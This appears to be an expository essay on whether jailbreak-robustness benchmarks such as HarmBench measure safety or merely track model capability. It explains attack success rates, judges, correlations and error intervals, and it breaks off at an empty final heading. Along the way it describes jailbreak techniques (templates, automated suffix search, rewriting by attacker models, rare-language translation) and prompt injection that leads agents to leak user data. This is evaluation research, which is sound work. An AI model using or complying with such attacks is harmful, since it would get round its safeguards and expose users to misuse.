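# Whether jailbreak-robustness benchmarks measure safety or track general capability

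## What a jailbreak benchmark scores and what a capability score is

Developers train AI language models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, including those for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input written to get such help anyway. Researchers use jailbreak benchmarks to measure a model's resistance. They give the model a standard list of harmful requests, reworded or disguised to get past its safeguards, and count how often it complies.

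Suppose a developer releases a new model that answers 80% of the questions on a set of exams, up from 65% for its predecessor. A standard collection of jailbreaks works on the new model 15% of the time, down from 40%. The developer announces the second improvement as progress on safety, but the four percentages don't show whether anyone worked on safety. A team may have spent months training the model against jailbreaks. Or, without any such training, the model may recognize disguised requests for the same reason that it does better on the exams.

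The name for the second story comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). Safetywashing means presenting an improvement in general capability as an improvement in safety. Researchers can do this in good faith, because the paper's definition requires only that people mistake a technique with no special safety benefit for safety research. Ren and colleagues compare AI with ordinary computing, where speed and security are fairly easy to tell apart. If the two were as entangled as capability and safety are in AI, a company could pass off a faster machine as a more secure one.

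Testing whether jailbreak-robustness benchmarks track general capability requires a robustness score and a capability score for each of many models. Both scores depend on choices that the final figure doesn't show.

### The parts of a jailbreak benchmark

A jailbreak benchmark has four parts: a list of harmful requests, an attack that turns each request into a prompt, a target (the model under test), and a judge that decides whether the target's answer counts as a success for the attacker. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), for example, assembled 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text only and 110 with an image, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) used 100 requests, about a quarter of them from HarmBench and a related competition, and added a public archive of successful jailbreaks. Both tested models like Llama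 2 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, but *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) still presents HarmBench as a standardized framework for this kind of testing.

To write HarmBench's requests, Mazeika and colleagues drew on the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies and left out requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. They also worried about requests whose answers anyone can look up. One of them searched Google for 20 random requests from AdvBench, an older list, and found answers to half. The same search found no answers to 20 of HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which come with a specific document or situation attached.

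Suppose a developer has forbidden a harmless placeholder request, "Explain how to open the blue door". A tester first sends the request as written, and the target refuses. The attacker, who may be a person or another model, then rewrites the request, and the tester sends the new version. This time the target produces three paragraphs about the blue door. The judge receives the original request and the answer, and returns a 1 for success. It should return a 0 if the target refuses again or writes about the history of doors instead. The tester repeats the process for the other 99 requests on the list. If the judge returns a 1 for 23 of the 100 requests, the attack success rate (ASR) is 23%.

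Mazeika and colleagues write this as a formula. For a request *y*, an attack *g* that produces *N* prompts *x*₁ to *x*_N, a target *f* and a judge *c*:

ASR(*y*, *g*, *f*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

So the rate describes an attack and a target together, as scored by a particular judge, and a model has no single attack success rate. The formula averages over attempts, but there are other ways to count. If the attacker writes ten prompts about the blue door and two of them work, the rate for that request is 20%. A tester who counts a request as a success when any prompt works would score it 100%. JailbreakBench's archive is closer to this second method because each entry gives one final prompt for a request, whether it worked, and how many queries the attack used to find it.

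The score depends on the judge as much as on the attack. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to keep a target's competence out of the score, so they trained a language model to mark an attempt as successful if the target clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if it wrote computer code that does not run. For copyright requests, a separate program instead checks whether the answer contains the protected text. Other researchers use judges that score how useful the answer would be to the attacker, which can give a quite different success rate on the same answers.

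Judges also make mistakes. Chao and colleagues tested six of them on 300 prompts and answers against the majority vote of three human experts, who agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The best judge, the language model Llama 3 70B with a prompt that the team wrote, matched the majority vote in 90.7% of cases. HarmBench's judge matched it in 78.3%, and wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. A simple rule that searches the answer for stock phrases matched it in 56%, not much better than guessing. Mazeika and colleagues found that with the phrase-matching judges of earlier work, changing the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the target may write could change the measured attack success rate by up to 30%. They fixed the number at 512, while JailbreakBench's default is 150.

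A target that refuses every request would get a perfect score on these measures. Chao and colleagues therefore pair each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic, and flag any model or defence that refuses more than 90% of the benign requests. They call this a sanity check, which is a fair description because a model could refuse most of the benign requests and still pass.

Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different settings. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues), a collection of safety tests from Stanford University, also reports a HarmBench score, based on 321 prompts and a language model's ratings of how harmful each answer is. This score can't be compared with one from the original HarmBench paper without further work.

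### Fixed and adaptive attacks

An attacker can write prompts in advance and reuse them on every target. These fixed attacks (Ren and colleagues call benchmarks that use them "static") take little effort to run, and every model gets the same test. But they become less useful once the prompts are public, because a developer can train the next model to refuse them. Chao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did this with one popular template.

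In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the prompts in response to the target or defence. Some methods search automatically for wording that makes a compliant answer more likely. Others have another language model read each refusal and rewrite the prompt. HarmBench includes both kinds. It also includes transfer attacks, in which the attacker tunes a prompt on one model and then sends it unchanged to another, so the receiving model faces a fixed attack.

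The choice affects what a low success rate can mean. Chao and colleagues note that reusing prompts written for an undefended model gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate against a defended one. An attacker who studies the defence can still use those prompts and may find better ones. In the opening example, both models faced the same collection of jailbreaks, so the drop from 40% to 15% applies only to those fixed attacks.

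### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Some studies of robustness mix jailbreaks with prompt injection, a different problem in which the user is usually the victim. Someone hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and an AI agent working for the user reads it and follows it, for example by sending the user's private data to a stranger.

Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it to mean jailbreaking. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into a model, whereas prompt injection is an attack on an application and is possible only if the application joins a developer's trusted instructions to text from an untrusted source. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, has a category of "direct" prompt injection that would include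 much of what Willison calls jailbreaking. In Cisco's summary, this category covers an adversary who types the input personally, sometimes to obtain malicious content. In "indirect" prompt injection, the input arrives through a third party's channel, as with a hidden instruction.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different defences. Resisting a jailbreak mostly means recognising that a request is harmful. An injected instruction may be harmless in itself ("forward this message"), and the agent's mistake is to take orders from the wrong person. A model could be good at resisting one and bad at resisting the other, so a result about prompt injection is at best indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Researchers still often study the two together. Ren and colleagues examine a prompt-injection test alongside HarmBench, and Willison, in *Prompt injection*, discusses a 2025 paper in which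 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attack twelve published defences from both fields.

### Capability scores

A capability score is one number that summarises a model's results on many tests of knowledge and reasoning. These might include MMLU (a large set of multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Ren and colleagues compute a capability score from a dozen such tests, weighting them along the direction in which models' results differ most. The research organisation Epoch AI also publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts 41 benchmarks on one scale and gives a model more credit for doing well on the harder ones.

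A single capability score can summarize many tests because models that do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, took twelve tests from a public leaderboard in July 2026, including tests of paid professional work, and compared 96 model configurations with results on all twelve. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean that all the tests put the models in the same order). Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives a median correlation of 0.79 for tests within one subject area and 0.68 for tests from different areas. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests.

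Test scores correlate partly because the tests overlap in content. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) traces an extra link between MMLU and GSM8K to the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. A more important reason is that training a larger model on more data tends to improve its results on most tests at once. According to Zhu, when Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the part of each score that a model's scale would predict, the mean correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Finally, as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a sample that spans a long period will show high correlations whatever the tests have in common.

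Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) say in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch's index, that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity. Their data show some specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall scores predicted, and several did worse than predicted on a test that uses images.

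### Compute, size, date and test scores

Writers on this subject often say that some property improves "with scale". They may mean any of four things.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders usually have to estimate it. Where developers publish no figure, Ren and colleagues use a common rule, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and their count is what people usually mean by a model's size. Models of the same size can differ in training compute. By this rule, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² operations, and one of the same size trained on 15 trillion tokens takes more than seven times as many.

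Release date is a cruder measure, but it is public. Developers of leading models now mostly don't disclose parameter counts, and Zhu uses release date instead. It accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the twelve tests. Release date reflects everything that changed between releases, including better data and training methods, and possibly more safety work.

Test scores are the most direct measure of what a model can do, but they also don't always track compute. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a statement from Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably less. Another commenter points out in a reply that the statement covers most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Developers can evidently raise test scores by means other than more compute.

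These distinctions matter when two studies seem to disagree. Mazeika and colleagues compare robustness with parameter count within families of models from the same developer, while Ren and colleagues compare it with test scores and compute across developers. Both could be right about scale and still report different results, because they measure it differently.

### Base models and chat models

Developers first pretrain a modern language model to predict text, which produces a base model. Further training turns the base model into a chat model, which follows instructions and usually refuses harmful ones. A base model has had no refusal training, so when it fails to give a harmful answer, which can still happen, there must be another reason. Ren and colleagues therefore analyse base and chat models separately, and a figure for one class should not be applied to the other.

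*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a later stage of Anthropic's training, reinforcement learning, that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. The same stage can raise the exam results and lower the attack success rate, so a reader of the developer's announcement cannot separate the two effects by comparing one new model with one old one.

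## How the correlation with capability is calculated, and what it showed for jailbreak benchmarks

Ren and colleagues, in a 2024 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, compared dozens of models to find out whether safety scores rise with capability. If the models that do best on exams are also the hardest to jailbreak, a developer can expect a more capable model to get a better robustness score. A better score needs some other explanation if the two rankings are largely unrelated.

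### From test results to a capability score

Ren and colleagues begin with a table of results, *A*, with a row for each of *n* models and a column for each of *m* capability tests. They list 14 tests, including MMLU, GSM8K, the harder mathematics test MATH, and several tests of common sense. They rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that a test with scores from 20% to 90% doesn't count for more than one with scores from 70% to 80%.

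The next step is to calculate how similarly each pair of tests ranks the models. These correlations fill a second table, *C*, with *m* rows and *m* columns. The method uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, because a few extreme models can distort the ordinary (Pearson) correlation.

They then extract the leading eigenvector, *v*, from *C*. An eigenvector of *C* is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by *C*, so that *Cv* = λ*v*, where λ is a single number called the eigenvalue. The leading eigenvector is the one with the largest λ. Its entries are used as weights for the tests. Tests whose results agree more with those of the other tests get larger weights. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results, and *Av* lists the scores for all the models. The ratio λ/*m* is the share of the variation in the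 models' rankings that *v* accounts for.

In an imaginary example with three tests, vocabulary and history correlate at 0.8, and mathematics correlates at 0.4 with each of them. The weights are 0.63 each for vocabulary and history and 0.46 for mathematics. The eigenvalue is 2.09, so the direction accounts for 2.09/3, or 70%, of the variation. A model that is one standard deviation above average in vocabulary and history, and average in mathematics, scores 1.26, while a model that is one standard deviation above average only in mathematics scores 0.46.

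Ren and colleagues did this separately for 24 base models and 22 chat models. A single direction accounted for 72% of the variation among the base models and 71% among the chat models. If every pair of the 14 tests were equally correlated, these percentages would imply a correlation of about 0.7, which is close to what Zhu and Epoch AI found on other tests.

The scores are meaningful only within the set of models used to calculate them, and adding or removing models would shift them. In a preprint of the same paper, which uses a somewhat larger set, Ren and colleagues give the smallest chat model a score of −7.56 and the best one 4.85.

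The capability scores closely follow training compute. Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of compute for both classes of model, although the label on their plot gives 0.94. The more capable models in this set are therefore nearly the same ones that were trained with more compute. All of them have openly downloadable weights, and the newest date from the spring of 2024. Ren and colleagues mostly left out closed models such as GPT-4o, because some of the tests need internal probabilities that outsiders cannot easily get. GPT-4o scored clearly higher than any open model on a reduced set of tests, so the sample lacks the strongest models even of its own time.

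### From capability scores to a capabilities correlation

To find the capabilities correlation of a safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues run it on the same models, rank the models by their safety scores, and compare this order with the order of their capability scores. They use Spearman's correlation again. If no two models tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of model *i*.

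Five hypothetical models have capability ranks 1 to 5, where 5 is the most capable. On one safety benchmark they rank 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, where 5 is the safest. The differences between each model's two ranks are 1, −1, 1, −1 and 0, and their squares add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/120 = 0.8. More capable models are mostly safer here, with two pairs of neighbours swapped. On another benchmark the same models rank 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. The squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 26)/120 = −0.3, and it would be hard to see any pattern by eye.

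The team sets the sign so that a positive correlation means more capable models tend to score as safer. For HarmBench they use the attack failure rate, which is one minus the attack success rate, so a negative correlation means that attacks tended to succeed more often against the more capable models in the set. The preprint prints these correlations as percentages, so −31.4% means a correlation of −0.314.

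The sign convention is easy to get wrong. MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark that uses text adventure games to measure, among other things, how often a model seeks power. In the conference version, Ren and colleagues report a capabilities correlation of 0.46 for its power-seeking score and conclude that power-seeking decreases with scale. In the preprint, they report −0.46 for the same score, which under the same convention means that power-seeking increases. One of the two signs must be wrong. The values for the HarmBench jailbreaks are negative in both versions, so they don't have this problem.

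A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. If five models, from least to most capable, have attack success rates of 20%, 19%, 18%, 17% and 16%, the capabilities correlation is 1, the same as if the rates were 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. A reader raised this point in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's post about the paper. Nobody will advertise a tiny improvement as a great advance in safety, however closely it follows capability. The reader suggested reporting either the correlation together with how much the scores vary across models, or only the slope of the line, which shows how much a score rises with capability.

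### The results for adversarial robustness

Ren and colleagues group two different kinds of test under "adversarial robustness". The first kind contains no harmful requests. In AdvGLUE, the model answers ordinary questions about language after someone has added typos, swapped words or inserted irrelevant sentences. AdvGLUE++ uses stronger versions of these changes, and AdvDemonstration puts misleading worked examples in the prompt. The model passes all three by giving the right answer, so one would expect a more capable model to do better.

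The HarmBench tests ask for something harmful, and the model passes by not providing it. One of the four sets, direct requests, contains the harmful requests with no attempt to get past the model's safeguards. The other three use jailbreaks, one of them with templates that people wrote and shared online. For TAP-T, another language model wrote and refined the prompts. For GCG-T, an automatic search found a string of text to add to the request.

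The table gives the capabilities correlations from the conference version and from the preprint, which covers 27 base models and 26 chat models.

| Test | Base models, conference | Chat models, conference | Base models, preprint | Chat models, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | – | 0.68 | – | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | – | 0.58 | – | 0.46 |
| AdvDemonstration | – | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HarmBench direct requests | −0.54 to −0.41 | −0.37 to 0.24 | −0.66 | −0.18 |
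| HarmBench human jailbreaks | – | −0.38 to −0.22 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| HarmBench TAP-T | – | −0.42 to −0.32 | −0.79 | −0.43 |
| HarmBench GCG-T | – | −0.34 to −0.19 | −0.62 | −0.28 |

In the conference columns, the ranges for direct requests cover six categories of harm. The ranges for the three jailbreak sets cover three versions of the capability score, which Ren and colleagues recalculated using only mathematics tests, only knowledge tests, or only common-sense tests. Human jailbreaks, for instance, correlate at −0.22 with mathematics, −0.38 with knowledge and −0.30 with common sense. Ren and colleagues do not state which class of model these figures describe, but the figures are close to the preprint's values for chat models and far from those for base models.

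Scores on the tests with altered questions track capability, but scores on the jailbreak tests do not. Ren and colleagues found that GLUE, whose questions AdvGLUE alters, has a capabilities correlation of 0.62 on the parts that AdvGLUE uses. The alterations barely change this figure, so AdvGLUE mostly measures whether a model can answer GLUE's questions. A developer who reported a better AdvGLUE score as progress in robustness could be accused of safetywashing.

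The claim that safety benchmarks track general capability looks much weaker for jailbreaks, at least on these data. More capable chat models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. Ren and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. In their results they write that capability is "anti-correlated with robustness on HarmBench", but in their discussion they write that jailbreak robustness "remains uncorrelated with general capabilities". In the preprint they call the correlations "low", which fits both descriptions.

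The correlation is clearly negative among base models, and on every HarmBench test it is weaker among chat models. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the further training that chat models receive. On the MITRE part of CyberSecEval 2, which measures whether a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, the correlation is −0.25 for base models and 0.55 for chat models. So some kinds of refusal did improve with capability once developers had trained models to refuse. On a prompt-injection test from the same collection, the correlation is near zero for both base and chat models (−0.02 and −0.17).

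### Fixed prompts under the name of "dynamic" robustness

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* summarizes its findings by contrasting "static" robustness, which correlates highly with capability, with "dynamic" robustness, which does not. The study's jailbreak attacks were fixed, with every model receiving the same prompts, although this summary could easily suggest that the attackers adapted to each target. The "T" in TAP-T and GCG-T stands for transfer, and the paper describes all three jailbreak sets as transfer attacks. AdvGLUE is also a fixed attack, with alterations that researchers had tuned against older language models.

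The study does include a properly adaptive attack, but on image classifiers. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses the internal workings of the model under test to calculate small changes to each picture. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between resistance to PGD and ordinary accuracy, compared with 0.98 for a fixed collection of naturally difficult pictures. This partly supports their distinction between static and dynamic tests. However, nearly all the models in the PGD comparison had been trained against such attacks, at different strengths, and this training often reduces ordinary accuracy, so the negative correlation may partly reflect the choice of models.

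For language models, the negative correlations describe how chat models from early 2024 handled prompts that weren't tailored to them. They don't measure how well an attacker who studies the target model would do.

### Why hazardous knowledge gives a strong negative value

In the study by Ren and colleagues, WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has the most negative capabilities correlations. For chat models, they are −0.87 for biology, −0.86 for chemistry and −0.87 for cybersecurity. The study lists WMDP next to HarmBench under "malicious use", so these figures could be read as further evidence that capable models are easier to misuse.

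But WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, and involves no jailbreak or refusal. Its safety score falls as accuracy rises, so a model that knows more biology answers more of the biology questions correctly and gets a lower score. The negative correlation follows from this scoring. When Ren and colleagues define capability by knowledge tests alone, the correlations are even closer to −1, at −0.95, −0.93 and −0.96.

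Ren and colleagues skip the usual arguments for and against this line of research in the preprint because, they say, the negative correlation is obvious. WMDP is useful for checking whether a technique has removed dangerous knowledge from a particular model. Its correlation with capability across models mainly shows that models with more general knowledge also have more dangerous knowledge.

### How much 22 models can show

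Some of the published correlations are inconsistent. For the "harmful" category of HarmBench's direct requests, a plot in Ren and colleagues' paper shows correlations of 0.08 for chat models and −0.51 for base models. A table in the same paper lists 0.24 and −0.42 for what appears to be the same category. The preprint's values, 0.07 and −0.54, are closer to those in the plot, so the plot and the table may come from different runs of the analysis.

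The gap between 0.08 and 0.24 is small next to the uncertainty in either figure. The paper's tables of correlations give no margins of error. In the conference's checklist for authors, Ren and colleagues answered that their plots report error bars and that the other data have "their own internal noise". Neither answer addresses the main problem, that a different set of 22 models could have given a different correlation.

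One can estimate how different with a standard approximation due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. It converts a correlation *r* into

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

and puts a 95% interval of ±1.96/√(*n* − 3) around *z*. Converting the two ends back gives an interval for the correlation. Take −0.38, the value for both human jailbreaks and TAP-T when capability means knowledge. Here *z* is −0.40 and, with 22 models, the margin is 0.45. The interval for *z* runs from −0.85 to 0.05, and the interval for the correlation from about −0.69 to 0.05.

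That interval is consistent with a strong tendency for more capable models to be easier to jailbreak, and also with no tendency at all. With 22 models, such an interval excludes zero only if the correlation is above about 0.42 or below about −0.42. None of the nine jailbreak correlations in the conference version is that large, although TAP-T with common sense falls just short. In the preprint, which has 26 chat models, the interval for TAP-T does exclude zero, running from −0.70 to −0.05, but the intervals for human jailbreaks and GCG-T do not. The data don't show whether the results are anti-correlated or uncorrelated, which may be why the team could call them both.

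The concern about safetywashing is that jailbreak scores might simply track capability. If they did, the correlation should be strongly positive, as it is for AdvGLUE (0.68, with an interval from about 0.36 to 0.86). Even the least negative of the nine jailbreak correlations, −0.19, has an interval that ends at 0.25, which is hard to reconcile with a strong positive relation between capability and resistance to these attacks.

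The approximation treats the models as independent, but they are not. The 22 chat models come from seven developers, and seven of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 series. Models in a series share much of their training data and safety training. If Alibaba had trained that series to refuse a little more firmly, all seven data points would have moved together. The true intervals are therefore probably wider than the calculated ones.

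The three negative correlations with capability are weaker evidence than three separate findings would be, because models that resisted one jailbreak set tended to resist the others. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which reuses Ren and colleagues' data and code, compares nine of their safety benchmarks with one another. Many pairs have very low correlations, but the three jailbreak sets correlate clearly, and the study averages them into one score.

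The correlations also depend on the measure of scale. When Ren and colleagues replaced the capability score with training compute, the correlations for chat models weakened from −0.31 to −0.15 for human jailbreaks, from −0.43 to −0.23 for TAP-T, and from −0.28 to −0.09 for GCG-T. Each shrank by about half or more, even though compute and capability rank the models in almost the same order. The correlations are therefore too sensitive to small changes in ranking to be reliable.

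The figures for base models are more reliable. The preprint's correlation of −0.79 for human jailbreaks, across 27 models, has an interval from about −0.90 to −0.59. Among the open base models of the time, the more capable ones produced more harmful answers under attack. But base models have had no refusal training, so this is weak evidence about how well safeguards resist attack.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small sample can mislead. It compares a test of whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of what an agent did with a test of whether the model, acting as an agent, carries out harmful tasks. Across the first seven models, the two safety scores had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harm and refusing to do it. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When seven models were drawn at random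 from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Fisher's approximation gives an interval of −0.94 to 0.22 for a correlation of −0.64 with seven models, which includes zero.

### What the sensitivity analysis left out

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations depend on the choice of models and capability tests. They refer readers to a sensitivity analysis of both, but the analysis they report covers only the tests. They removed one capability test at a time, recalculated the capability scores from the rest, and measured how far the scores moved using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. As a rule of thumb, they treat a value under 0.2 as negligible.

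For base models, removing MATH, MMLU or GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) had a small effect on scores, and removing any other test had a negligible one. Chat models were more sensitive. Removing any one of six tests had a small effect, and removing BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, had a medium one. Some models' scores changed much more than average. Removing MATH, for example, disproportionately affected Falcon 40B and Gemma 7B.

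This shows that no single test dominates the capability score, but not how dropping a test would change the capabilities correlations, which the team did not report for HarmBench. The closest evidence is the comparison of mathematics, knowledge and common sense, in which all nine jailbreak correlations stayed negative and the correlation for a given attack varied by up to 0.16.

The team also did not remove models one at a time, which would have been more informative. In the imaginary example above, removing the fourth model changes the correlation from −0.3 to −0.6, while removing the fifth instead changes it to 0. With 22 models, removing one has much less effect, but removing a whole series such as Qwen 1.5 could change the correlation a lot. Leaving out each developer's models in turn would have shown whether the negative sign depended on one company.

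### Newer models

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* warns that correlations may change as models improve. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, seemed less tied to scale when models were weaker, but by 2024 it had a capabilities correlation above 0.8. The correlation for jailbreak robustness could also rise, particularly because developers have put much more effort into refusal training since 2024.

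The study by Wang and colleagues is the closest to a replication on newer models. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, including closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their capability score, the average of standardised results on MMLU and GPQA, is simpler than Ren and colleagues'. To test jailbreaks, they put each of 50 forbidden requests into three published templates and had a language model grade the answers. The correlation between capability and safety under attack was 0.08 across 21 models. After they added more models, it was 0.34 across all 41, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60.

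The correlation has therefore changed from slightly negative to slightly positive. Wang and colleagues are cautious about the rise from 0.08 to 0.34 within their own study because the interval for the difference includes zero. The gap between the two studies is larger. Ren and colleagues' most comparable figure is −0.31, for human-written jailbreaks on 26 chat models. That is about two and a half standard errors from 0.34 by Fisher's method, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for some dependence among the models.

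But the studies differ in almost everything else, including the requests, the templates, the judge, the capability score and the developers. The templates may be the most important difference. Wang and colleagues took theirs from a paper published in 2023, so developers had a year or more to train their models against them. On one template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the team averaged over three. If the companies with the most capable models also did the most to block well-known templates, there would be a positive correlation even if capability itself had no effect. The correlation within individual developers' models averaged 0.26, which suggests that differences between companies don't fully explain the overall correlation, though each company supplied only a handful of models.

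A correlation of 0.34 is also far from tracking capability, since it means that one ranking accounts for only about 12% (0.34 squared) of the variation in the other. Wang and colleagues found that the jailbreak score was more closely related to AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. After they adjusted for capability, the correlation between the two was 0.72 across 19 models, though resampling by developer gives a wide interval, from 0.17 to 0.97. Some agreement is to be expected because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but Wang and colleagues' measure of capability does not explain it.

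In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 chat models from 31 families to see whether tests meant to measure the same thing rank models similarly. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole families, which accounts for related models in a way that Fisher's method does not. Like Ren and colleagues, they found that several kinds of safety test, including those for ethics and bias, agree more closely with capability tests than with one another. Refusal tests were an exception. The overall findings held for models from before October 2024 and for later ones.

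However, the refusal tests often agreed poorly with one another, with some correlations near or below zero, so a single figure for the correlation between capability and refusal would depend heavily on the refusal test chosen. Desai and colleagues also found that how closely two tests agree depends more on their format than on their subject. In their regression, sharing a format (multiple choice, exact-match answers, or free answers graded by a language model) had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a subject.

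Part of the gap between AdvGLUE's correlation of 0.68 and HarmBench's −0.3 could come from their formats, whatever the two tests measure. AdvGLUE has fixed right answers, like most capability tests, while HarmBench has the model write freely and a judge evaluate the response. In Desai and colleagues' data, one refusal benchmark has a multiple-choice form, and its ranking of the models is closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of free-response refusal tests.

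## Refusing to help versus being unable to help

Some judges, including HarmBench's, count any clear attempt to help as a success for the attacker, while others count only useful answers. The choice affects any comparison with capability, because a model can fail to give a useful harmful answer either by refusing or by complying and getting the answer wrong. Refusal training makes refusals more likely, and wrong answers become less likely as general capability increases.

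The share of attempts that give the attacker a useful answer is

P(useful) = P(comply) × P(useful | comply)

P(comply) is the probability that the target complies with the request, and measures its willingness to help. P(useful | comply) is the probability that the answer is useful if the target complies, and measures its ability.

Suppose that three imaginary models face the same jailbreaks.

| Model | P(comply) | P(useful given compliance) | P(useful) |
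|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Large | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Two judges score the same answers from the three models. The first counts every non-refusal as a successful attack, which gives success rates of 90%, 60% and 20% for the weakest, medium and strongest models. Robustness improves steadily with capability, and the capabilities correlation is 1. The second judge counts only useful answers, which gives rates of 18%, 36% and 19%. The medium model is now the least safe, the other two are about equally safe, and the capabilities correlation is −0.5.

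The rate of useful answers rises when ability grows by a larger factor than compliance shrinks. From the small model to the medium one, ability triples and compliance falls by a third, so useful answers double. From medium to large, ability grows by a factor of only 1.6 and compliance falls by two thirds, so useful answers fall. Ability can't rise above 1, so differences in that rate among strong models must come mostly from refusals. A developer who neglected refusal training would see the rate keep rising until ability levelled off. This may partly explain why Ren and colleagues found such strongly negative correlations among base models, which have had no refusal training.

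### Scoring the usefulness of an answer

Early jailbreak research mostly measured whether models refused to help. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues had reported for attacking GPT-4 by translating requests into a rare language, but the answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

They built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, to measure ability as well. It has 313 forbidden requests, chosen so that a person with internet access could write a good answer to each within an hour, which makes the answers fairly easy to check. A language model records whether the target refused (1) or not (0), and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, which the team rescales to between 0 and 1. The score is

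score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

An answer that doesn't refuse and gets a 3 for specificity and a 2 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 0.25)/2, or 0.375. The refusal factor roughly matches willingness and this average roughly matches ability, though an answer can be specific and convincing and still be wrong.

To check StrongREJECT's score, five people rated 1,361 answers from four models under 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that looks for refusal phrases overestimated the human ratings by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT's judge by 0.01. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase-matching judge's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank the more dangerous jailbreaks below the less dangerous ones.

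Although HarmBench's judge was designed to ignore competence, it did almost as well as StrongREJECT's. Its average error was 0.01, and its rank correlation was 0.82, against 0.85 for StrongREJECT's. It does require the target model to attempt the request, which rules out much of the empty text that phrase matching accepts. Ren and colleagues' correlations for HarmBench therefore probably avoid the worst form of this problem, although a judge that scored usefulness could still have made them more negative.

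Souly and colleagues then ran 37 jailbreaks against GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Most scored far lower than their inventors had reported. A few worked very well, and an attacker who could pick the best jailbreak for each request would have scored at least 0.95 against each model.

One explanation for the low scores is that jailbreaks make the target model less able to answer. A low score from a safety-trained model can't confirm this, because the model may be refusing to help, so Souly and colleagues ran two experiments that ruled out refusal as a cause. In one, they sent the jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. In the other, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless MMLU exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in the safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers.

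The drop in quality is convincing, but its link with jailbreak success is less convincing. The team used phrase matching to measure how well each jailbreak overcame refusals. A jailbreak that makes the target model write gibberish also stops it from writing "I'm sorry", so the gibberish that lowers the quality of the answers also makes the jailbreak look successful.

### The jailbreak tax

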